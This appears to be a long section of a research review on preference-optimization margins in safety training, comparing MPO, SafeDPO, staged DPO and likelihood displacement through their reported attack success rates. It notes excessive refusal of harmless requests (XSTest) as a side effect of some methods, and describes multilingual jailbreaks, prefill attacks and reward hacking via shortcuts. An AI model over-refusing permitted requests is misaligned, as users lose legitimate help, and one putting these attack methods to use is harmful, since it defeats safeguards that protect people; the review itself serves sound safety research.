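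$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta M_t - M_d)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h_d - h_d^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2\big]$$

M_t is the model's length-normalized margin on a pair in the target language, such as Swahili. M_d is the reference model's margin on the same pair in the dominant language, which is English for Llama and Gemma. The second term keeps h_d, the model's internal representation of the English prompt, close to its original value so that training does not worsen the model's English.

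This loss has a target margin, whereas DPO's loss always falls as the margin widens. Suppose β is 1, as it was for Llama, and a pair has a margin of 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Training then raises the Swahili margin by making the refusal more probable or the harmful answer less probable, and this effect weakens as the margin approaches 1.58. If the margin overshoots, the squared term lowers it. For Gemma and Qwen, β was 1.5, so the target is two thirds of the margin in the dominant language.

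Training used 100 pairs in each of seven languages. The main test was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English questions that native speakers had translated by hand. On Llama, MPO cut the average ASR over six languages from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO on the same pairs cut it to 14.7%. In Swahili, DPO left the ASR almost unchanged at 37.1%, while MPO cut it to 10.8%. The MPO model also had wider length-normalized margins than the DPO model in every language. Its average MT-Bench score was slightly higher than before training. The ASR fell less on the other models, from 11.0% to 6.8% on Gemma and from 37.6% to 30.3% on Qwen.

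These comparisons are hard to interpret because the methods differ in more than the margins they produce. Ordinary fine-tuning on the safe completions, with no margin in the loss, already lowered Llama's ASR to 22.3%, so part of the improvement comes from practice at refusing in each language. SimPO, which trains on the length-normalized margin directly, lowered it only to 23.0%. This counts against the idea that the width of this margin matters most, though Zhao and colleagues don't report how far SimPO widened it.

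### Varying the target

More informative are the runs in which Zhao and colleagues kept the loss and the data and changed only the target. When Llama's margins had to match those of Arabic instead of English, the average ASR was 17.0%. With Swahili's small margins as the target it was 44.5%, and with Bengali's 58.2%, nearly twice the rate before training. In another series, every pair had the same fixed target:

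| Target margin | Average ASR on MultiJail | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No MPO training | 31.9% | 5.17 |
| 0.1 | 56.9% | 4.82 |
| 0.5 | 21.2% | 5.09 |
| 1.0 | 7.2% | 4.99 |
| 1.58 | 5.1% | 5.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.1% | 4.47 |
| 5.0 | 3.2% | 4.69 |
| 10.0 | 2.4% | 4.16 |
| 20.0 | 3.4% | 4.65 |
| The pair's own English margin | 6.0% | 5.25 |

The ASR falls with every increase up to 2.0 and then levels off. This is probably the best evidence that widening margins can make a model safer, because the amount of Swahili or Bengali in the original training data is the same in every row.

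The fixed target of 1.58, which is the average English margin, produced a slightly lower ASR than MPO itself and nearly the same MT-Bench score. Zhao and colleagues write that it brought only limited gains, and conclude that a model needs each pair's English margin. Their figures don't support either claim. At least on Llama, the average width seems to account for almost all of the effect, and the pair-by-pair information adds little.

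Wider target margins can worsen a model's general performance. At a target of 2.0, the MT-Bench score in Arabic fell from 5.4 to 3.4, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to excessive changes to the weights. They tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, but not whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Some of the safety gain at high targets may therefore come from models refusing too readily.

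It is less clear that a language's own margin determines its ASR. When Swahili supplied the targets, the loss did not push the Swahili margins to change, because they already matched, yet the Swahili ASR rose from 37.8% to 81.9%. When Arabic supplied the targets, its ASR instead fell from 16.8% to 4.1%. The fixed target of 0.1 was above the original average margins in Bengali (0.04) and Swahili (0.05), so it should have widened them if anything, but their ASRs rose to 59.4% and 85.1%.

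Several explanations are possible. An average of 0.05 can hide some pairs with wide margins, which a target of 0.1 would pull down. Training on the other languages may also have changed the Swahili margins indirectly. Zhao and colleagues report the targets for these runs but not the final margins, so there is no way to check. A simple reading that fits all these results is that training changed a general tendency to refuse, which the languages largely share, and that the margin in any one language is a rough indicator of that tendency.

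Two further variants made Llama less safe than it was before training. In one, Zhao and colleagues took the English target from the model being trained instead of the reference model, so the loss could fall when the English margin shrank toward the others. The average ASR rose to 64.7%, and the English ASR rose from 14.6% to 56.5%. Making margins similar across languages evidently doesn't help if the margins are small.

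In the other variant, they removed length normalization, and the average ASR was 45.1%. They take this as evidence that length biases the margin, and they may well be right. But the same text usually takes many more tokens in Bengali than in English, so without normalization the English margin is also a poor target for a Bengali pair. Removing normalization also makes the first term of the loss much larger relative to the second. The result shows that MPO needs length normalization, but it is weaker evidence about which margin best predicts safety in a model someone else trained.

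### Adding an offset to DPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, widened margins within English. Their method first repairs the preference data. If the preferred completion is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two, and if both are unsafe, they discard the pair. They then add an offset Δ to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m - (h_r - h_p)\,\Delta\big)$$

m is the implicit margin, and h_p and h_r are 1 if the preferred or the rejected completion, respectively, is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe completion, the loss becomes −log σ(m − Δ), and the pair's weight in training is σ(Δ − m) instead of σ(−m). With Δ = 10, a pair with a margin of 5 has a weight of 0.993 instead of 0.007, so training keeps pushing the two completions apart. With β = 0.1, as in these experiments, the log-probability margin has to change by 100 before the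 weight drops to one half.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF with offsets of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and tested it on about 3,000 held-out entries. The share of safe answers was high at every setting, including 0. An offset of 50 made the model less helpful. They had expected the offset to matter little in the end, because the ideal model under their theory gives unsafe completions a probability of zero. Its margin is infinite, so no finite offset can change which model is best. The offset only affects how training reaches that model. *BSO* (2026) treats safety training as matching probability ratios, and accordingly describes the offset as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective.

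The sweep is not a very good test of wide margins, however, because a model that already gives safe answers nearly all the time has little room to improve. Kim and colleagues also added the offset to three versions of ordinary DPO, which did have room. The table gives the percentage of answers that an automated cost model judged safe:

| Training pairs for DPO | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
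| More helpful answer preferred | 38.6 | 43.8 | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| Same, but only pairs whose preferred answer is safe | 50.5 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 62.1 |
| Safer answer preferred | 76.8 | 86.3 | 90.1 | 93.9 |

Safety improves with every increase in the offset. The reason is ambiguous in the first row, because some of its pairs have an unsafe answer labeled as better than a safe one. For those pairs the offset has the opposite sign and reduces their influence, so the gain could come from ignoring bad labels. In the second row the preferred answer is always safe, so the offset can only increase the required margin, and the share of safe answers still rises by 12 points.

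None of the three versions reached SafeDPO's 97.2%, and Kim and colleagues conclude that repairing the data matters more than the offset. That seems right for this dataset, given how many of its preferred answers are unsafe. Reversed labels also limit what a developer can learn from margins. A model trained on them can have wide margins in favor of the harmful answers and still show good preference accuracy on similar held-out pairs.

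SafeDPO gave fewer harmful answers than DPO trained to prefer the safer answer, but it refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to 200 unsafe prompts, but it fully or partly refused 12.4% of 250 harmless ones, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. The DPO model responded safely to 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and fully or partly refused 4% of the harmless ones. Kim and colleagues ran this test with an offset of 10 but not 0, so the extra refusals could come from the offset or from the repaired data. Human raters found a similar trade-off, judging 94% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 50% helpful, compared with 43% and 87% for the model before preference training.

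### Margins by category and by pair

SafeDPO applies the same offset to every pair of a safe and an unsafe answer, regardless of the type of harm. Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that such uniform treatment produces models that look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. Their method gives each category its own margin, which adapts during training. Results from Kumar and colleagues suggest the problem is real. After ordinary DPO, their models gave harmful answers to 7% of requests involving hate, harassment or violence but to 36% of those involving fraud, a category that made up 2.5% of the training prompts.

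To widen margins, *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) adds a penalty of λσ((δ̃ − δ)/α) to the DPO loss, where δ is a pair's log-probability margin, δ̃ is the median margin and α sets the scale. The penalty is largest for pairs with margins well below the median. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, raising λ from 0 to 3 moved the whole distribution of margins upward and improved the ranking of pairs. The quality of the model's answers, which GPT-4o judged against the original model's, peaked at λ = 2 and then declined. Ru and colleagues suspect that a large penalty outweighs the main loss.

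At λ = 2, the penalty alone raised the length-controlled win rate by about one to two points on each of four models. These experiments measured general helpfulness and included no safety test, so they bear on robustness only by analogy. They resemble Zhao and colleagues' results with fixed targets, where widening the margin also helped up to a point and then damaged general ability. Margins don't always reveal this kind of over-optimization. In Ru and colleagues' experiment, they kept growing after the answers had begun to get worse.

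### Wider margins and English jailbreaks

The experiments with MPO and SafeDPO mostly used plain requests. Zhao and colleagues' closest test to an attack was CSRT, a set of harmful requests that each mix up to ten languages. MPO lowered Llama's ASR on CSRT from 18.1% to 1.6%, but attackers usually use stronger methods than mixing languages.

Kumar and colleagues used real jailbreaks to compare ordinary DPO with a staged variant, starting from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without built-in safety training. The staged variant sorts the training pairs from easy to hard, according to whether the model's own answer resembles the safe or the unsafe completion. It then trains on one third of the pairs at a time, starting with the easiest. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

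The staged models' average log-probability margin on held-out pairs was about 2.5 times that of the DPO models. Their average attack success rate over five jailbreaks was 20.9%, against 37.4% for DPO, and it was lower for every attack on every model. Some of these attacks searched for a new prompt against each model, so the improvement wasn't only because old attacks failed to transfer. The staged models refused almost no harmless prompts on XSTest. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. It agreed with human labels on 93% of a sample of 200 and erred mostly by missing harmful answers.

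DPO and the staged method ranked held-out pairs almost equally well. On Llama, they ranked 88.9% and 90.0% of pairs correctly, and on the other two models they differed by less than three percentage points. Margin width therefore distinguished the safer models much more clearly than ranking accuracy did. Im and Li's guarantee gave no reason to expect this, because it concerns only the sign of the margin.

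Kumar and colleagues also offer an explanation. They measured how far each method lowered the log-probability of every token in 200 unsafe completions. Summed over all tokens, the staged method lowered it about three times as much as DPO, and between tokens 20 and 100 it lowered it 2.7 times as much. Lower probabilities on these later tokens should make the model less likely to continue a harmful answer after a prefill attack, which forces the model to begin with the first 20 tokens of a harmful text. On Qwen, the prefill attack succeeded 60.0% of the time after DPO and 23.5% after staged training. If this explanation is correct, a wide margin helps against this attack when it comes from lower probabilities throughout the unsafe answer, not just in its opening words.

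The wide margin might still be a by-product of better training. The staged method changes the order of the examples and updates the reference model twice, which lets the model move further from its starting point. Either change could improve refusals and widen margins without the wider margins causing the better refusals. Kumar and colleagues claim only that the margin is a plausible indicator of the model's confidence.

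They also report a possible exception. The staged method's margin grew faster with half of the training data than DPO's did with all of it, but on Qwen the half-data model gave harmful answers to 46% of requests, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 33% for DPO. This was a single run, and the reversal disappeared with a training set four times as large.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which documents the safety training of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports a clearer exception. In one DPO attempt, the margin on the training pairs reached 1.0 and the model ranked nearly all of them correctly, but the answers it generated to harmful requests did not change, even on the training prompts. The paper's explanation is that the margin compares two fixed texts, whereas the first token the model generates largely determines whether it refuses. An implicit margin of 1.0 is also not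 especially wide, and can leave compliance far more likely than refusal if the model strongly favored complying before training.

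## How a margin can widen while refusals become less likely

In the failed Brazilian-Portuguese run, the margin grew but the model's answers stayed the same. Preference training can even make a model comply more often while its margins grow. A margin is the difference between two texts' log-probabilities, so it fixes the ratio of their probabilities but not the total. The remaining probability can go to any other text.

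Suppose a model can answer a harmful request in only three ways: refusal A, refusal B and compliance C. A rater prefers A to B, perhaps because A is more polite, and the developer trains the model on that pair.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusal A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Probability of refusal B | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Probability of compliance C | 0.10 | 0.799 |
| Log-probability margin of A over B | 0.69 | 5.30 |
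| Total probability of refusing | 90% | 20% |

Before training, the safe completion A was twice as probable as the unsafe completion B, and it is now 200 times as probable. With β = 0.1, the implicit margin has risen from 0 to 0.46 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.49, so the training curves look healthy. But the model now complies with the harmful request 80% of the time, up from 10%.

A log-probability margin of m guarantees that the less preferred text has a probability of at most 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5% here, but it sets no minimum probability for the preferred text. In this example, training can raise A's log-probability by at most 0.51, which would bring its probability to 1. Most of any large increase in the margin therefore has to come from making B less probable.

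The margin of A over C would have revealed the problem, because it falls from 1.79 to −1.39. A margin between a safe and an unsafe completion can mislead in the same way as a margin between two refusals. If B is one particular harmful answer and C stands for all the others, the same numbers describe a safe-unsafe margin that widens from 0.69 to 5.30 while refusals fall from 60% to 20%. This is mathematically possible for any pair, and only experiments can show when it happens.

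### Displacement on a single prompt

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues say likelihood displacement occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred completions. They call it benign if the completions that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the example, displacement would have been benign if the probability A lost had gone to another refusal.

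Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, long completions, training on many examples at once, or the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues used as simple a setup as they could. They asked three models whether they would say statements from the persona dataset about whether the ends justify the means. They first trained the models on one-word answers with supervised learning, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with one word preferred over another. They repeated this for up to ten prompts per pair of words and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

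| Model | Trained preference | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Words of a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

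When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning. A single prompt and a single word are enough to produce displacement, so none of the earlier explanations is necessary for it. Displacement also appeared in models trained without the supervised round.

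The detailed results are less dramatic than the table, which gives the largest fall between any two steps of a run. The preferred word had often risen steeply before it fell, and after 100 steps it was on average more probable than at the start for four of the six pairs. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average after five steps, in all eight usable runs. But after 25 steps, the words that had gained most were nearly all spellings of "no". In Gemma and Llama, words with a different meaning were among the top gainers in only a few runs, and only early on. The catastrophic kind seems to have been brief in these experiments, and it was uncommon outside OLMo.

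### Why similar completions cause it

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the geometry of the model's internal vectors. As in Im and Li's theory, the score of a token z is the inner product of its own vector W_z and the internal features of the text so far, here called the hidden embedding h. For one training prompt with a preferred token y⁺ and a less preferred token y⁻, the log-probability of the preferred token changes at the rate

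$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\pi(y^+) = w\Big[\,m - \big(1-\pi(y^+)+\pi(y^-)\big)\,W_{y^+}\!\cdot W_{y^-} - \sum_{z\neq y^+,\,y^-}\pi(z)\;W_z\cdot\big(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big)\Big]$$

Here w is a positive weight that depends on the loss, and m is never negative, so only the last two terms can lower the preferred token's probability. The term with W_{y⁺}·W_{y⁻} lowers it when the two tokens have similar vectors. The sum lowers it when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction W_{y⁺} − W_{y⁻}.

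The same direction determines which other tokens gain. Suppose each word has two coordinates, one for how well it fits as a one-word reply and one for how affirmative it is. Let "No" be (1, −1), "Never" (0, −1) and "Yes" (1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (1, 0). The negative meaning cancels because both words share it, leaving only the fit as a one-word reply, which "Yes" also has. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" therefore makes "Yes" more likely. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but Razin and colleagues found something similar in them. When they split the difference between "Yes" and "No" in Llama-3-8B into a part along the vector for "Yes" and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part was longer, at 0.71 against 0.49.

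The result depends on the hidden embeddings changing during training. If they stay fixed and only the token vectors change, the rate above reduces to w(1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻))‖h‖², which can't be negative. Im and Li make this assumption in their theory of how margins generalize, so displacement can't occur in their setting when there is only one training prompt.

With several training prompts, displacement can come from other pairs even if the embeddings are fixed. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request x with "No", and is also trained to prefer "Certainly" over "Yes" on a harmless prompt. If the model already gives "Certainly" more probability than "Yes" on x, and the two prompts have similar embeddings, training on the harmless prompt makes "No" less probable on x and moves probability towards "Certainly", even though the two pairs don't contradict each other. Razin and colleagues found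 that the embeddings of different prompts almost always have positive inner products, so this spillover may be common when developers mix helpfulness pairs with safety pairs. They proved the effect only for one-token completions.

### The CHES score

For completions of ordinary length, the hidden embeddings at every position matter too. The formula gains a sum over all pairs of positions, in which each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2. On average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. They set them all to 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

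$$\text{CHES}(y^+,y^-) = H^+\!\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2,\qquad H^{\pm}=\sum_{k} h_{x,\,y^{\pm}_{<k}}$$

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred completion, and H⁻ is the same sum for the other completion. A higher score means that the model represents the two completions more similarly and that the preferred one's likelihood should fall further during training. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

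To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two general preference datasets, then trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always led to larger falls in the probability of the preferred completions, whichever model was trained. On the lowest-scoring subset, that probability rose. Neither the edit distance between the two completions nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the falls.

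The raw CHES score has a length bias that matters a lot for safety data. Suppose two refusals have average hidden embeddings of (2, 1) and (2, 0.9), and a harmful answer has an average of (1, 1). Each refusal has 20 tokens and the harmful answer has 100. The raw score is −40 for the two refusals and 4,000 for the first refusal and the harmful answer, which makes the safe-unsafe pair look far more dangerous. The length-normalized score uses averages instead of sums and gives −0.1 for the two refusals and −2 for the safe-unsafe pair, so the two refusals now score higher, as expected.

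Razin and colleagues use the normalized score in their safety experiment, which is sensible in practice, but the theorem contains sums, not averages. Taken literally, the unnormalized score predicts severe displacement whenever a short refusal is paired with a long harmful answer, as in much of the safety data in use. However, the actual coefficients are small wherever the model assigns a token high probability, so long texts probably count for less than their length suggests.

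### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

The safety experiment began with two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred to non-refusals. If both answers were of the same type, a general-purpose reward model chose between them. The researchers set aside 15% of the prompts for testing, which left about 370 for training. They then ran one pass of DPO with β = 0.1.

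The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. Meanwhile, the average loss fell below its starting value of 0.69. Given the shape of the DPO loss, this is possible only if the average implicit margin had widened from zero. The log-probability of the preferred completions fell by an average of 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. A fall of 48 makes a text about 10²¹ times less probable.

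In one training example, the prompt asked for an email inviting retired women to join a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's answers were refusals, and they differed by only a few words. After training, the model wrote the email. The training objective didn't reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the change.

The best evidence for the objection that margins don't determine behavior is the case of a Gemma model that refused to explain how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency but complied after DPO. Other researchers still use this case to motivate new methods, as in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026). However, it matters which kind of margin widened.

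### Most of these pairs had no unsafe completion

For more than 70% of the prompts, both completions were refusals. Like the margin of A over B, the margins on those pairs measured a preference for one wording of a refusal over another. A developer who tracked only margins between refusals and harmful answers would have ignored them. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates dropped just as they had with the full data. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model also gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the drop.

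*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) helps explain why such pairs do harm. In its analysis, a DPO step makes a completion more probable if its true chance of winning a comparison is higher than the model currently implies, and less probable if it is lower. Two almost identical refusals should each win about half the time, so training on accurate labels would barely change their probabilities. But the dataset contains only one comparison between them, and the loss treats the winner as certain to win, so training keeps widening the margin between two refusals that barely differ.

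This problem affects safer models more when they generate their own training pairs. If a model refuses 80% of the time and its two answers are independent, 64% of the pairs contain two refusals. At a 95% refusal rate, 90% do. Without a label for each completion, many of the margins on these pairs will therefore not measure a difference in safety.

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The table's first column lists the training data and loss, and the middle columns show the average change in the log-probability of the preferred completions.

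| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO, all pairs, with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO, human-labeled "gold" pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO, the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose, by more than with the supervised term |

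Each gold pair contains one refusal and one harmful answer, written by various other models and labeled by people. Training on these pairs caused no displacement. This may be partly because the learning rate was only a fifth of that for the original pairs, and because text from other models tends to start with a low probability, which leaves more room for it to rise. But the result is also what one would expect if similar completions cause the displacement.

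Models trained on the filtered data refused more often, even though the log-probability of the preferred completions still fell by 45.7 and 27.7. Apparently the probability moved from the preferred refusals to other refusals, so the displacement was benign. The supervised term made the preferred completions more probable but improved refusals less than filtering did. The probability of the preferred text is therefore not a reliable guide to refusals either, because a developer who saw only the middle columns would have ranked the filtered run second to last.

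Only about 18 pairs per model remained after filtering. So little training could explain why the refusal rate didn't drop, but not why it rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Pairs in which the judge had given both completions the same label tended to have the highest CHES scores, so discarding all of those pairs could probably provide much of the benefit. CHES would be more useful where no such labels exist.

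### Displacement with real safe-unsafe pairs

Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement always happens, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully. Later work suggests that displacement itself is very common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that average log-probabilities on a test set fell after DPO for both the preferred and the rejected responses. Displacement can therefore affect margins computed on held-out pairs too.

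In safety training, however, displacement can occur alongside fewer harmful answers. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) gave eight base models basic instruction training, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF using DPO, SafeDPO (the variant that adds an offset to the margin) or their own new loss. On Gemma-2, both DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred completions much less probable. Yet across the eight models, these two methods had some of the lowest attack success rates (ASRs) on four sets of harmful requests. They also lowered answer quality and made the models refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

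This is nearly the reverse of the SORRY-Bench result. The increase in unnecessary refusals suggests that some of the displaced probability went to refusals. Kumar and colleagues found that most of this dataset's preferred completions are themselves unsafe, so displacement might also be harmless here simply because it makes harmful text less probable. Cherednichenko and Klypa leave tests with jailbreaks to future work, so the low rates apply only to plain requests.

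Preventing displacement isn't enough to make a model refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports a failed DPO attempt in which the pairs set a good refusal against a harmful answer the model had written. The final implicit margin was 1.03, and 0.85 of it came from the refusals becoming more probable. With β = 0.1, the average refusal in the training pairs became roughly 4,900 times as probable, while the harmful answer became about one-sixth as probable. Although this was the opposite of displacement, the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, presumably because refusals had been so improbable to begin with.

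Supervised training on refusals later raised the second generation of this model from refusing about 1% to 3% of 218 held-out harmful requests to refusing 97.2%. The data and the underlying model had also changed since the failed DPO attempt, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss. The result is consistent with the SORRY-Bench experiment, where adding a supervised term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals.

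The remaining objection is mostly about what a margin can guarantee. The documented collapse in refusals came from pairs in which both completions were of the same type, and a margin between a refusal and a harmful answer would probably have narrowed on those prompts. With real safe-unsafe pairs, the gold data and the results on PKU-SafeRLHF show no such collapse. Training could still suppress one harmful answer while the model complies with another, but similar harmful answers share features, so making one less likely will usually make the others less likely too. That argument is weakest for harmful answers unlike any in the training data, which attackers have good reason to look for.

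### Losses that limit displacement

Most remedies change the loss so that it no longer depends only on the margin. The simplest adds a supervised term, −λ ln π(y⁺), to the loss. Razin and colleagues prove that this term adds λ‖∇ ln π(y⁺)‖² to the rate at which the preferred completion's log-probability changes. This amount is never negative, so it always works against displacement, though it may not outweigh it if λ is small. DPO-Positive adds a similar push only when the preferred completion has become less probable than it was at the start of training.

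Keeping the preferred completion's probability from falling limits the drop in refusals but doesn't prevent it. In the three-answer example, suppose that A can't fall below 0.60. B can still drop from 0.30 to 0.001, with the lost probability going to C. The margin of A over B would then reach 6.40, while refusals would fall from 90% to 60%.

Other methods limit how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected completion. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes this strength depend on the current probabilities of the two completions. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that take images as well as text, scales down the rejected completion's part of the loss. In the example, B would release less probability under such a limit. The DPO loss derives from a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces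 that penalty to address DPO's tendency to drive both completions towards zero probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) nests one optimization problem inside another, partly because DPO's behavior depends heavily on the supervised training before it.

Cherednichenko and Klypa's loss is a useful contrast with methods that aim for wide margins. For a pair with log-probability margin M, it is

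$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(M+\tau) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y^+,\,y^-\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The second part penalizes any increase or decrease in the probability of either completion. In the three-answer example, the shift towards compliance lowers the first part by only 0.17 (with τ = 1, the value they chose) and adds about 2.3β to the second. The shift therefore increases the total loss if β is above roughly 0.07, whereas it reduces the ordinary DPO loss. A drawback for safety data is that the penalty also keeps harmful completions near their original probability.

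The constant τ reduces a pair's weight in training at smaller margins. A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and at a margin of 5 the weight is 0.002. SafeDPO's offset has the opposite sign, so pairs keep influencing training until their margins are very wide. With τ, Cherednichenko and Klypa still report attack success rates close to DPO's, along with better answers and fewer unnecessary refusals. They don't compare the final margins, but τ should make them narrower than DPO's. If it does, very wide margins aren't necessary for safe answers to plain requests.

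### Measuring the total probability of refusal

A developer can avoid the ambiguity by directly estimating the quantity in the last row of the three-answer table. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which studies how to preserve refusals when someone fine-tunes a model on harmful data, does this with 22 human-reviewed refusal openings. For each harmful request, it adds up the model's probabilities of beginning its response with each opening.

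Across five models, harmful fine-tuning lowered this total from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. With the study's defense in place, it was 0.34–0.77. Unlike margins, these totals mean the same thing for every model. They would also have shown the drop from 90% to 20% in the three-answer example, if the list covered the openings of both refusals.

The method takes only slightly more compute than calculating a margin, because nobody has to generate or judge full replies. But its list can give wrong results in the same ways as a keyword judge's list of refusal phrases. Sampling full replies to some of the same requests would show how often this happens.

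## Wide separation in the training pairs alongside high attack success

Even if training shifts probability from harmful answers to refusals, a margin can be wide for reasons that have little to do with safety. Suppose one model wrote every safe completion in a training set and another wrote every unsafe one. Training can then widen the margin by favoring the first model's phrasing, whether or not the answer refuses. This is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right label on the training pairs but isn't what the developer wanted the model to learn. When a model's reward rises through a shortcut but its behavior doesn't improve, researchers call it reward hacking.

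The main evidence for this in safety training comes from Wang and colleagues. They fine-tuned six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and ran DPO on each set. They tested each resulting model on 100 harmful requests from the standard AdvBench collection and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. In the table, a reward model determined which responses were "best" and "worst", and the averages and ranges cover the six models.

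| Preferred completion | Rejected completion | Average ASR | Range | Average ASR, keyword judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer in the dataset | Model's own | 56.5% | 31–69% | 85.7% |
| Larger model's answer | Model's own | 54.8% | 33–69% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer | Model's own | 53.8% | 30–66% | 77.3% |
| Best answer from the six models | Worst of the same | 28.3% | 3–45% | 63.2% |
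| Human-preferred answer in the dataset | Human-rejected answer | 25.7% | 4–41% | 73.7% |
| Best answer from 11 models | Worst of the same | 22.2% | 4–39% | 36.3% |
| Best of the model's own answers | Worst of the same | 14.3% | 1–29% | 54.2% |

As judged by GPT-4o, pairs made only from a model's own answers gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) for all six models, though sometimes by only two or three requests. This method also performed best when Wang and colleagues took the prompts from another safety dataset. Pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own gave an average ASR almost four times as high.

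Under the keyword judge, the pool of 11 models instead scores better, probably because that judge misses refusals phrased in unusual words. For one Mistral model trained on its own answers, the ASR is 68% with the keyword judge and 3% with GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's verdicts are questionable too. In one published example, the prompt asked for a script to exploit software and the model only described what such a script should do, yet GPT-4o gave the reply the maximum harm score. The ASR here may therefore measure a model's willingness to help more than how much help it gives.

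### What a loss near zero says about the margin

With GPT-4o's answers as the preferred completions, the training loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps and stayed there. With the model's own answers on both sides, it stayed higher and fell slowly. Wang and colleagues don't report margins, but the DPO loss L on a pair depends only on the implicit margin m, so one can calculate it:

$$m = -\log\left(e^{L} - 1\right)$$

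The table also gives the pair's training weight, σ(−m), and the change in the log-probability margin relative to the reference model for β = 0.1, the value used in this study.

| Loss | Implicit margin | Weight in training | Change in log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 26% | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 9.5% | 22.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 1.0% | 46 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.1% | 69 |

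Because the loss curve is convex, an average loss of 0.01 means that the average margin is at least 4.6 and the average weight is at most 1%. The GPT-4o pairs therefore produced much wider margins than the self-generated pairs, but the models trained on them were much less safe. A developer who chose the dataset with the wider training margin would have ended up with the less safe models.

During the first pass through the data, the loss on each batch is computed on pairs that the model hasn't trained on yet. A loss near zero after only a few steps therefore means that the model already had wide margins on new pairs from the same source, so held-out pairs from that source would not have revealed the problem. Margin theory predicts this kind of generalization when one simple rule fits all the data.

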